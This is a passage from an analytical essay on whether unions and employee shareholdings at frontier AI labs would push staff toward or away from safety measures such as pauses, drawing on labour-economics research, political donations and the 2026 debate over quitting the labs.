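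The $10 million figure is a reasonable starting point, since American agencies use about $13 million per life when they weigh the costs of safety rules. But economists derive such figures from small risks, and people want far more money per percentage point to accept a large risk. Richer people also pay more for safety. The early employee would therefore probably accept a delay that reduced the risk by much less than 20 points. The calculation also treats the shares as equally valuable to her whether she lives or dies. If she considers them worthless after her death, the basic threshold falls to a little over 2 points.

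An estimated fall of 10% is probably too high for a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to protect its models from theft, and investors still paid a record sum for its shares. The price also moves a lot for other reasons. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day close of just over $97, and Zinner gives the next day's close as $88.91. Staff who had seen their holdings lose 8% in a day might not panic over a month's delay for testing.

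In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. If investors believe that, a six-month pause by one lab alone could lower its share price by far more than 10%.

The benefit of a delay also depends on what other labs do. Suppose the engineer thinks a delay at her lab alone would reduce her risk by half a point, because the others would carry on, while a delay at every lab would reduce it by 2 points. On the table's figures, a delay at her lab alone would have to reduce her risk by 3 points to justify her vote, while a delay at every lab would have to reduce it by only 0.6. She should therefore vote against the first and for the second. She could sincerely support a slowdown across the industry and still vote against a pause clause in her own contract.

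### What staff have signed and paid for

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the count had reached 1,224 by the next day. The letter asks the US government to support international work on tools for a slowdown, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of signatures by company, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Google's staff had the lowest rate, though they should have signed most readily if shareholdings decided the matter, because their wealth depends least on one lab's speed. The comparison can't show that equity has no effect, since Anthropic's management endorsed the letter and the company probably attracts people who already worry about AI, but it does suggest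 that other things matter more.

The letter is weaker evidence of what a union would do. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, so employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. These executives presumably have a good deal of equity too, so large shareholders can evidently support a rule that binds every lab. Each lab loses less under such a rule than by acting alone, and the labs might even save money if they could spend less on computing to keep up with each other. The letter says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

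Some Anthropic staff have gone further than the letter and asked whether the company should stop training better models now, even if competitors don't, according to a New York Times essay quoted in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026). Amodei rejected the idea. The essay appeared the day before the shares began trading, when staff had more to lose than ever. This is the best evidence that shareholdings don't determine every employee's view, but nobody has said how many people asked, or how they would have voted.

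Political donations are more informative than signatures, because they cost money and some went against a boss's politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million by the end of June to Leading the Future, a political fund whose network opposes candidates and groups that want stricter AI rules. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 in total to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier labs, according to Fearn (2026). Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI staff also gave to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York whom Brockman wanted to lose.

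OpenAI employees gave $12.6 million in 39 contributions, according to a table the news site Transformer compiled in June. Brockman's single gift to Leading the Future made up 99% of the money, but 37 of the contributions went to Bores or to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Some people gave more than once, so there were fewer than 37 donors to the two candidates.

These donors may not have been defying their employer. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has given nothing to such funds and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. However, Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports, citing a spokesperson, that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was consulted when Leading the Future was being set up. At Anthropic, staff gave in line with their chief executive, so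 their donations reveal little about whether they would put safety above the company's interests.

There were also only seven OpenAI donors, and they were supporting laws that would bind OpenAI's competitors as well. They gave an average of about $31,000 each, roughly a tenth of what the engineer in the basic example would lose.

A few people have risked much more, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. He expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI stopped making equity conditional on signing after the practice became public, but most departing staff had apparently signed by then. By contrast, OpenAI's staff may have been protecting the value of their shares when they revolted in November 2023, since many who signed the protest letter had shares to sell.

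### What research on employee ownership has found

Economists have studied employee shareholders for decades, mostly in older industries. Their results don't support a simple claim that owning shares makes workers reckless.

*When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), by Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck, compares listed American companies in which employees held at least 5% of the votes with other listed companies. Those with employee voting power invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks and grew more slowly. The paper concludes that workers used their votes to protect their wages and jobs as well as their shares. If lab staff behaved the same way, they would slow their employer down.

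The comparison has two weaknesses. In the study, "risk" means business risk, such as unsteady profits, and a company that avoids it could still sell something dangerous. The workers studied also had more to lose from a pay cut or redundancy than from a fall in the share price. Anthropic's employees often have more to lose from a fall in the share price, since a typical stake of over $1 million is worth several years' salary.

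Options may have a different effect from shares. An employee whose option lets her buy shares at today's price gains if the price soars, but loses nothing more once it falls below that level, so she may favour a gamble. *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation* (2015), by Xin Chang and colleagues, found that companies which gave ordinary staff more options produced more and better patents, mainly, it concluded, because options encourage staff to take risks. This effect is probably weaker for Anthropic's existing options. Their average exercise price is $2.91, so holders lose almost as much as shareholders when the price falls.

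The most worrying evidence is that stock options may discourage whistleblowing. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that American companies accused of misreporting their finances granted ordinary employees more options while the misreporting was going on. Those that granted the most were less likely to face a whistleblower. The study can't prove that the options kept people quiet, but an employee who knew the accounts were false would have had good reason to keep the share price up. An engineer with shares in her lab would be in a similar position if she knew it had skipped a safety test.

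*ESOP Fables* (2008), by Peter Cramton, Hamid Mehran and Joseph Tracy, examined labour disputes at American companies with employee stock ownership plans, which hold shares on behalf of staff. It found that the plans shifted disputes away from strikes and towards less costly forms of pressure. Investors seemed to expect this, because share prices reacted about 50% more strongly to the announcement of a plan if it covered union members. A union whose members own shares might therefore be less willing to hold a research strike, whatever the cause.

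Employees who own shares in their company may still fight it, though. In 1994, employees of United Airlines took 55% of the company's stock in return for lower pay, and their unions gained seats on the board. In the summer of 2000, its pilots, who were among the largest shareholders, refused overtime during a pay dispute, and the airline cancelled thousands of flights. The pilots expected to gain more from a better contract than they lost on their shares. A safety delay wouldn't raise the pay of a lab's staff, so they would have to care about safety itself to fight for one.

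### Ways to weaken the incentive

Unions already use one of the proposed remedies, giving each member one vote regardless of shares. In a shareholder vote, employees with more voting shares have more influence. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as letting its founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a vote of that kind. If 100 members of a 1,000-person bargaining unit held $20 million each in shares and the other 900 held $1 million each, the 100 would have 69% of the votes if votes followed shares, but 10% in a union ballot. Equal votes stop the richest members from deciding the result, but each of the other 900 would still lose $100,000 if the shares fell by 10%.

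Staff can diversify by selling their employer's shares and buying other investments. An engineer with $3 million of vested shares and $3 million unvested could halve her loss from a delay by selling all her vested shares. The listing will make this much easier for Anthropic's staff as the restrictions expire. But the engineer can't sell her unvested shares, which are the ones that keep her at the company. If she bought a fund that tracks the American stock market, much of her money would go back into AI companies. Some staff may also sell enough to stop working. Palazzolo raised that possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing.

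Donation pledges help less than they seem to. If the engineer has promised half of her $3 million to charity, a 10% fall in the share price costs her $150,000 instead of $300,000, so half as large a cut in risk would make up for her loss. But the charity also loses money, and it loses more if the company matches her gift in shares. Anthropic reportedly offered early employees three dollars for each dollar of equity they pledged, up to half their grant, and later made the terms less generous. With a three-to-one match in company shares, the charity would be due $6 million and would lose $600,000. An engineer who cared a lot about the charity's work might then want a high share price more than she did before the pledge, and might feel better about wanting it.

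A union could also bargain over equity. It could ask the lab to pay more in cash and less in shares, though many members would resist giving up the chance of another rise in the share price. It could ask for vesting to continue during a strike, which would make striking cheaper but wouldn't protect anyone from a fall in the price. The most direct remedy would be a clause that gave staff extra stock units if a safety delay lowered the share price. With $300,000 of new units, the engineer in the basic example would have no financial reason to vote against the delay. Other shareholders would bear the cost, and somebody would have to decide how much of the fall the delay had caused, which would be very hard when the price can fall 8% in a day.

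## Would a union put jobs ahead of public safety?

Critics of unions think a lab's union would choose jobs over safety or conscience when the two conflicted, because it would answer to its members and most of them need work. An engineer who worries about the price of her shares can sell them, but she still needs a job. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued this in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, pointing to the unions of fossil fuel workers, police officers and dockworkers, whose interests often differ from everyone else's. The commenter expected a lab's union to want the company to "aggressively commercialize".

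The objection holds even if most of a lab's staff sincerely want safer AI. Their union could still give up a safety clause to save fifty jobs, because it represents the people in those jobs and not the public.

### Why union leaders protect jobs

Union leaders have to win elections. Unite, one of the two unions in the DeepMind union drive, re-elected Sharon Graham as general secretary in August 2026 by 68,694 votes to 31,130. She promised a "relentless focus on the jobs, pay and conditions of workers" (Tibbitts (2026), in *Sharon Graham re-elected as Unite General Secretary*). Her campaign had boasted of winning government contracts for British aerospace, while her opponent, Simon Dubbins, sat on the executive committee of the Palestine Solidarity Campaign (Green (2026), in *Unite's Sharon Graham faces challenge from her left*). Dubbins also promised to fight for members at work, so the result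 doesn't show what members think of the arms trade. But any candidate who asked aerospace workers to give up contracts would have given them a good reason to vote for someone else.

When a majority vote settles a single question, such as how many jobs to risk for safety, the outcome tends to follow the median member, whose view is in the middle of the group. Suppose that in a unit of 1,000 people, 200 would accept any number of layoffs for a pause, 250 would accept a few, and 550 would accept none. The 200 may have founded the union and may do most of its work, but a leader who wants to keep her post will side with the 550. Low turnout can weaken this effect. Only about 10% of Unite's members voted in August, so a committed minority could have won if it had turned out in large numbers.

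Unions also compete for members. In 2016 Unite showed some interest in moving defence factories to civilian work, but then backed the renewal of Trident, Britain's nuclear missile system. Diski's *Interests at Work* attributes this to pressure from members who worked on Trident, and perhaps to Unite's fear that they would leave for GMB, a rival union that strongly supports the defence industry. Similarly, if Unite and the Communication Workers Union backed a pause that led to job losses at DeepMind, unhappy members could join Prospect, which Google now lets into its UK offices.

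Safety demands are also vulnerable late in bargaining, when each side drops some of what it asked for. Suppose a lab's union has two demands left, a two-year ban on layoffs and a month of testing before each release, and management will accept only one. The union would probably choose the ban, because every member would benefit from it, while nearly all the benefit of the testing would go to people outside the lab, who can't vote on the deal.

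### Conscience in the arms industry

Unite's members include people who make weapons, so it has had to face this conflict openly. In March 2024 Graham told the union's staff that members' interests at work had the "first claim" on its priorities. *Unite Votes for Israel Arms Embargo* (Smythe, 2025) reported that she refused to support campaigns against arms factories unless the workers there agreed.

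The union's conference partly moved away from that position in July 2025. Unite (2025) resolved to support members who refuse to build, handle or transport weapons destined for Israel. It also promised full support to anyone whose employer can't assure them that their work doesn't break international law. But it ruled out any action that would put members' jobs at risk "without their consent". One delegate objected that workers should act against war crimes even if it means losing jobs. Smythe notes that the conference dropped or weakened several proposals for committees to carry out the policy.

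The consent rule would stop Unite from shutting an arms factory without the workers' consent, but DeepMind's engineers could still risk their own jobs. The promise about international law could even help an engineer who asked Google how a military customer was using her work.

Votes at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British unions, suggest that people are much readier to vote on conscience when the jobs at stake are not their own. In 2022 its delegates backed higher military spending by 2,556,000 votes to 2,469,000, in a motion about manufacturing jobs, according to the Morning Star. In September 2025 they reversed that policy by 2,871,000 to 2,291,000, LabourList's *TUC Congress* (2025) reported. Unite, Prospect and GMB, which all have members in defence, spoke against the reversal (Morning Star, 2025). Prospect (2025) defended the industry partly for its "thousands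 of highly skilled, unionised jobs". The university lecturers' union, which proposed the reversal, had members with far less to lose if military spending fell.

### How unions have affected their members' safety

Some of the best evidence that unions make work safer comes from American coal mines. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared injuries at 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 355 had a union for at least part of that time. She adjusted for differences such as size, age, productivity and extraction method. Union mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29 to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 across all the mines in those 18 years.

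Union mines also reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds, including those caused gradually by repeated movements. Morantz suspects that this reflects differences in reporting. Deaths are hard to hide, but a miner without a union may not report a sore back because he fears his employer, and a union may encourage some exaggerated claims.

The study can't prove that unions caused the difference. Morantz had no data on the age or pay of the miners at each mine, and the benefit appeared mainly at larger mines. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had mostly found no benefit. But many researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise. If so, her figures understate what unions achieved.

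The miners' union had safety committees that did their own inspections and accompanied government inspectors. Under the union's agreement with a group of coal companies, the committees could close a hazardous section of a mine in extreme cases. This is a useful precedent for anyone who wants a lab's staff to be able to delay a dangerous release, because the coal companies agreed by contract to let workers stop production.

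But miners who close a dangerous section are protecting themselves. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* doubted that workers would do as much about harms to others, such as pollution, and the miners' record doesn't show whether they would. Economists have since tested a very similar question.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Schauf and Schoonjans, 2022) uses 605 union elections to study toxic waste at American factories. It compares factories where the union narrowly won with those where it narrowly lost. These factories are probably alike in most other ways, so if they later handle waste differently, the union is a likely cause.

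A factory can release its waste into the air, water or ground, or its workers can treat it, for example by recycling it. Over the three years after a close union vote, the change in on-site releases was 14.7 percentage points higher where the union had won than where it had lost, and the change in on-site treatment was 59.3 points lower. Schauf and Schoonjans ruled out changes in output and shortages of money as explanations. They think unions try to spare their members the dangerous work of treating waste, so more of it is released. Schoonjans (2025), in *Better Safe than Sorry?*, adds that air quality got worse within five miles of these factories. She also gives the example of the Teamsters union, which in 2023 bargained with the delivery company UPS for air conditioning in its vehicles but not for a switch to low-emission ones.

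This supports the commenter's objection, with one important exception. Factories where the union won had fewer catastrophic releases, perhaps because of better training, and they did more to avoid producing waste. A sudden leak can injure workers as well as neighbours, so both groups want to prevent it. A union might likewise care more about an AI catastrophe that could kill its members than about a model that makes fraud easier. However, the people nearest a chemical leak usually suffer most, whereas an AI catastrophe would put lab staff in no more danger than anyone else.

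Research on hospitals suggests that unions can improve safety. *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2014) compared Californian hospitals where nurses voted for a union with those where the union lost. The hospitals with new unions did better on 12 of 13 measures of patients' health that depend on nursing, such as infections and deaths in hospital. The biggest improvements came in the year of the vote. The average effect was small, at about 6% of a standard deviation, and the comparison group had only 11 hospitals.

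Dube and colleagues also cite less favourable findings. One study found that deaths rose by more than 18% during the average nurses' strike, and another found that unions made no difference to the quality of care in nursing homes. A research strike at an AI lab would be much less dangerous than a nurses' strike, because nobody's life depends on a new model being finished on time.

Nurses and factory workers probably affected outsiders differently because only the nurses' interests matched those of the outsiders. A nurse with fewer patients has an easier shift and can look after each patient better. A factory worker who avoids handling waste has a safer shift, but the neighbours breathe dirtier air. Lab staff would sometimes be in the nurses' position, for example if they asked for more testers or more time to test each model. They would be closer to the factory workers if the safest choice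 was to build less, because some of them could lose their jobs.

### What unions have done about AI

*Unions for AI safety?* replies to sceptics that its author knew of no union that had tried to speed up its industry. American construction unions now come fairly close to doing so. In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI, and in April it announced an agreement on building a data centre campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that unions whose members build data centres have also led opposition to proposed moratoriums on them.

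Unions have a strong reason to put jobs ahead of public safety. Without data centres, American spending on private nonresidential construction would have fallen by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. In Northern Virginia, one electricians' local has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of data centre work. Roughly seven in ten Americans oppose data centres in their area, but the leaders of the wider labour movement have been reluctant to join the opposition.

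Other unions have taken different positions. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in using AI, and its president does not support a national moratorium on data centres. Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office and professional staff, argued in September that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology these centres make possible. Mills Rodrigo notes that some unions are also organising against AI in their workplaces, as the journalists at POLITICO did.

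These positions mostly match what the critics predict. Electricians' unions support AI because it brings their members work, while Turner's union is much more hostile because office staff could lose work to it. Neither case shows what a union would do about a dangerous model, because construction unions have no say over testing and Turner's main concern is what AI will do to workers. Lab staff are unusual because they earn their living by building AI and could also lose their jobs to it.

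### Why a lab's staff might choose differently

Giving up a military contract threatens fewer jobs at a lab than at an arms factory. If a missile factory loses its only customer, the staff may have nothing else to make. In the 1970s, shop stewards at the British company Lucas Aerospace proposed making civilian products instead, including kidney dialysis machines and heat pumps, but management rejected the plan. Google's researchers would not need such a plan, because most of them already work on a general model with millions of civilian users. The objection that a union would protect jobs first is therefore weak when applied to a veto over weapons work, unless the government punishes the whole company. It is much stronger when applied to a long pause in AI development.

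Protection from dismissal could also help the public even if a union never bargained over safety. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* pointed out that job security is a standard part of union contracts and makes it less risky to report a danger. The extra injuries reported at union mines are consistent with this, though exaggerated claims could explain some of them. In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang cite evidence that unions help workers claim unemployment benefits they are entitled to, and found that government safety inspections became more common at workplaces where a union had narrowly won its election.

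This seems the best reply to the objection, because it relies on something unions already want for their members. But a clause that protects an engineer who reports a skipped test would also make it harder to dismiss the manager who skipped it, if he belonged to the bargaining unit. A union might also give only half-hearted support to a whistleblower whose report could close her colleagues' project.

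Another reply is that lab staff have their own reasons to want slower progress. The same commenter argued that employees might lose a raise or a bonus if AI develops slowly, but could lose their jobs if it develops fast enough to automate them. This fear is realistic, because labs are already automating a growing share of research. But an engineer who fears automation doesn't need slower AI if the lab promises not to replace her. Such a promise would be easier to win and would let the lab keep developing models just as quickly. The DeepMind campaign's demand for a say over AI that affects members' jobs is consistent with seeking job protection rather than slower AI.

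Staff could protect both their jobs and the public by asking for a rule that a qualified person must check any safety test run by an AI system. Outsiders would need to review such rules regularly, because a union might keep defending the checks after they stopped catching mistakes.

Supporters can also point to Google workers' reasons for organising. The union drive at DeepMind began with objections to military work, and staff later added terms on redundancy. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google in California, told KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) that he kept politics out of the office until 2023, when he learned how Israel was using the company's technology in Gaza. People who join for such reasons would probably give up more for a principle than the average union member.

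But founders don't control a union for long. If the DeepMind unions win recognition, colleagues who care mainly about pay and job security will have good reason to join, and they will vote on later agreements. The founders' commitment is also largely untested, because DeepMind has had no layoffs in years.

### If a pause meant layoffs

No lab's union has yet had to choose between pausing training and protecting its members' jobs, so this answer is inferred from how unions have behaved elsewhere. Suppose a lab plans to stop training new models for six months and says it must therefore cut 200 of the 1,000 jobs in the bargaining unit.

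The union would probably begin by disputing the need for layoffs. The lab could still sell its existing models and would have plenty of testing and security work for people who normally train new ones. If management agreed to move staff to that work, most members would have little reason to oppose the pause, except that their shares might lose value.

If management insisted on layoffs, the vote would depend heavily on who expected to be laid off. Suppose losing her job would cost an engineer a year's pay, or $400,000. If all 1,000 people faced the same one-in-five chance of being laid off, the expected cost to each would be $80,000. An engineer who valued her survival at $10 million, as in the earlier example about shares, would vote for the pause only if it reduced her risk of being killed by AI by at least 0.8 percentage points. Few people would expect that much from a pause at one lab,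 so the union would probably oppose it.

The calculation changes if the newest employees have to leave first, as many American union contracts require. The other 800 would then keep their jobs and could vote for the pause even though 200 colleagues would lose theirs. Some would refuse out of solidarity, but unions have often accepted layoffs on these terms. The most sought-after researchers could also vote for a pause with little risk to themselves, because they could find another job within days.

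Members might accept more layoffs after a frightening test result, particularly if they had seen it themselves. A warning from management would probably be less persuasive, since members might suspect the lab of using safety as an excuse to cut costs.

Even a union that opposed a pause could not easily prevent it. A British employer that plans 100 or more redundancies must consult staff representatives for at least 45 days before the first dismissals take effect, but it could stop training models on the first day of consultation. The greater danger is that a union expecting layoffs would never ask for a pause, or would quietly drop the demand during bargaining.

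The union and the lab could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance that the lab will lay nobody off because of a safety pause. Keeping 200 people employed at $400,000 a year for six months would cost $40 million. In the earlier example of a research strike, each month's delay cost the lab $250 million in profit. At that rate, a six-month pause would cost $1.5 billion, and the guarantee would add less than 3%.

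## Would collective action change who stays at which lab?

Even with a guarantee against layoffs during a pause, some staff might leave. Engineers who thought the pause was foolish could join a faster lab. If the union asked for a pause and lost, the people who cared most about it could join a more careful lab. Over a few years, these moves could matter as much as any clause the union won, because they would change who votes, who runs the tests and who objects.

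### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Hirschman had wondered why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries first, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. Managers could also ignore the lost business because the state covered the losses.

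Labs care more about departures than those railway managers did, at least when the researcher who leaves is hard to replace. But managers don't learn what to change from a resignation unless the person explains it, and they lose someone who might have kept pressing them.

Unions give workers more voice, so they should make them less likely to leave. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff found that American union members quit considerably less often than similar workers on similar pay, although the members reported being less satisfied with their jobs. Freeman and Medoff's explanation was that members could complain through the union instead of leaving. Union contracts also often reward long service, and workers lose those rewards if they move, which may explain part of the effect.

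If the finding carries over to labs, a recognised union at DeepMind would keep some people who would otherwise have left. It probably does for complaints about managers or workload. It is less likely to hold for an engineer who objects to the Pentagon contract, because Google can refuse to discuss that contract with the union, which would then give her little reason to stay.

### When opponents leave a careful lab

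Suppose a safety-focused lab has 1,000 staff, and its union wants four more weeks of testing before each release. The demand has 600 supporters and 400 opponents. If 200 of the opponents leave, support rises from 60% to 75% (600 out of 800), even though nobody has changed their mind.

The union would find its next ballot easier to win, but the lab would have lost half its internal critics, probably the more outspoken half, and some of them may have been right. If an engineer says that the extra four weeks of tests would find nothing new, somebody ought to check her claim, and her colleagues are less likely to do so after she leaves. Her new employer also gains an experienced person who wants to go faster.

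Hiring replacements would undo only a little of this. Support would be 72% if the lab hired 200 people who split 60 to 40 like the original staff, and 80% if all 200 agreed with the union.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that some people leave labs they find too cautious. One commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* remembered articles about people who had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they thought Google had become slow. Departures from two smaller technology companies are better documented. In 2020 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told staff to keep political causes out of work and offered severance pay to anyone who disagreed. About 60 people, or 5% of the staff, took it. When the software company Basecamp restricted political discussion at work the following year, about a third of its staff left.

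These cases show that a dispute over a company's values can change its workforce within weeks. But in both, management made the rule and paid people to leave. A union would have no reason to pay its opponents to go, and any opponents with unvested shares would lose money by leaving. No frontier lab has a recognised union yet, so it is conjecture that a union's safety demands would drive out its opponents.

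### When protesters leave after losing

At another lab of 1,000 people, only 100 are safety-minded. They campaign for a pause, lose, and 50 of them move to a rival. The safety-minded share of the lab they left falls from 10% to about 5% (50 out of 950). If the rival also had 1,000 staff, 300 of them safety-minded, the safety-minded share there would rise from 30% to 33%.

In Britain, the fall could leave a union below the 10% membership it needs to apply for recognition. If all 100 safety-minded staff had joined and nobody else had, membership would have been exactly 10% before the move and about 5% afterwards.

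Whether the public is better or worse off depends on where 50 careful people do more good. They might do more at the rival, especially if managers there listen and it is about to build the most dangerous model. But a lab that already has 300 such people probably needs another 50 less than the lab they left, where some teams may now have nobody who would notice a skipped test. The same commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* made this argument, noting that when people move to a lab that prioritises safety, unions elsewhere have fewer members who care as strongly about it.

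Safety-minded staff sometimes leave in groups. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year. He thought they had given up one by one, without coordinating. Jan Leike, one of the most senior to leave, had gone to Anthropic.

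The timing of departures from OpenAI fits the theory quite well. In November 2023, staff acted together to bring back Sam Altman, and the directors who had dismissed him lost. Many people who shared the directors' doubts left over the following year. This is the closest thing to a real case of people leaving after their side lost a collective fight. But OpenAI also broke up its main long-term safety team in 2024, and some people might have left over that even without the revolt.

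Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, according to a 2025 report from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which has the best figures on moves between labs. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, against 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. So lab staff were moving towards the company with the strongest reputation for safety. But the figures don't show why they moved, and Anthropic was also growing quickly and could offer shares that were rising in value. The figures also cover engineers in general, so they can't show whether OpenAI's remaining staff had become less careful.

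### When employers screen applicants

A lab could also reduce its share of safety-minded staff without anybody leaving. If the lab where 100 of 1,000 staff are safety-minded doubled in size in a year while rejecting every applicant it expected to object, the safety-minded share would fall from 10% to 5%, just as it did when half of them resigned. For a fast-growing lab, hiring may therefore matter more than resignations.

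The commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* predicted that if safety-minded people became known for wanting to slow the company down, hiring teams would start to filter them out. A right to refuse military work could give companies another reason to screen candidates, because a manager who can't assign an engineer to a project after hiring her has good reason to find out her views first.

Employers in other industries have done this. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator discovered that a body called the Consulting Association kept secret files on more than 3,000 construction workers. Over 40 companies used the files to vet applicants, and some files noted that a worker had complained about safety on a building site.

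British and American law both forbid employers to reject applicants for belonging to a union, but neither clearly protects an applicant who just says in an interview that AI development should slow down. A British tribunal might treat that view as a protected philosophical belief, as one did with a belief in man-made climate change in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). The applicant would still have to show that she was rejected because of it, which would be hard because labs turn down most applicants and seldom explain why.

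There is no public evidence that any frontier lab screens out likely objectors when hiring. Public letters have made such screening easier, since a recruiter can look up who signed them. But so many executives signed "Pacing the Frontier" that rejecting its signatories would be awkward.

Labs can also select for loyalty. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are more "Dario-pilled" than staff at other labs, meaning they follow their chief executive and his mission unquestioningly. The employee works for a competitor, but the comment suggests how a lab could be full of people who worry about AI and still have few who would oppose management. The same employee said some Anthropic staff are nevertheless warming to organising, partly because they dislike changes in corporate governance that would centralise power.

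### The argument over quitting

In the autumn of 2026, several writers who agree that AI could kill everyone argued about whether people who believe this should work at the labs. Scott Alexander opposed a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to his description, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA is the view that careful companies and countries should stop building advanced AI even if others continue, and that worried employees should quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable, even if they think their employer is better than its competitors.

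Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but he doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks humanity's chances depend largely on the most careful labs staying ahead and using their lead to make AI safe. A call to quit would weaken those labs most, because their staff are the most likely to listen. This is the same worry as in the example of the 50 people who leave, except that these staff would leave the industry instead of joining a rival.

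Mowshowitz agrees that the world should prepare in case a global pause fails, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doesn't think every worried person has to work on that preparation. He expects reasonable forms of quitting to do more good than harm even if the race continues, though he says he is unsure. He thinks people who leave major labs and raise the alarm have obviously had an effect.

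Jacob Coxon, the best recent example, worked on making models more capable at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and quit four months later, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026). On 9 September he announced on X that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and Fortune (2026) found that none of four earlier episodes had produced such a quick response from both parties.

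Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. But this time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

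Coxon's warning therefore seems to have worked partly because other people had stayed. If Hubinger and Benton had quit years earlier, nobody inside could have confirmed it. Hirschman came to a similar view in a 1993 essay on East Germany. He argued that emigration had weakened the opposition for decades by removing the regime's critics, but that in 1989 the sight of so many people leaving led those who remained to protest. However, we can't tell from Coxon's case how much attention a resignation attracts by itself, because the heads of several labs called for a slowdown in the same few days.

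Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) describes a version in which a lab stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if its competitors don't follow. Nobody has to leave, and the lab keeps its careful people in case the race resumes. A union could ask for this kind of pause. Irving warns, however, that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors will do. A clause based on his plan would need a simple test for resuming, such as a fixed date by which another named lab must have stopped.

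In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning that keeps careful people at the labs. He thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everybody did the same. Staff at any lab can tell themselves that they are the good side and must stay ahead of the bad one, and if they all do, the race continues. He adds that outsiders who hear lab staff warn of catastrophe and then see them building at full speed may wonder whether they are looking at a "death cult". If so, outsiders would find a warning more believable from someone who has quit.

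Alexander replied that he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army just because war is evil, or to leave Twitter and let bad people dominate it. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and instead compares a lab to a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies. Which comparison a reader prefers will depend on whether they think a careful lab protects the public or is part of the danger.

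Both comparisons leave out the option of staying and refusing the work together with colleagues, which Alexander supports in his essay on unions. A soldier who tried that would face a court martial, but a researcher in Britain might be able to do it lawfully. This option would suit someone who accepts Alexander's point that careful labs need careful staff but is unwilling to help train the next model.

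### Sofia Liguori's resignation

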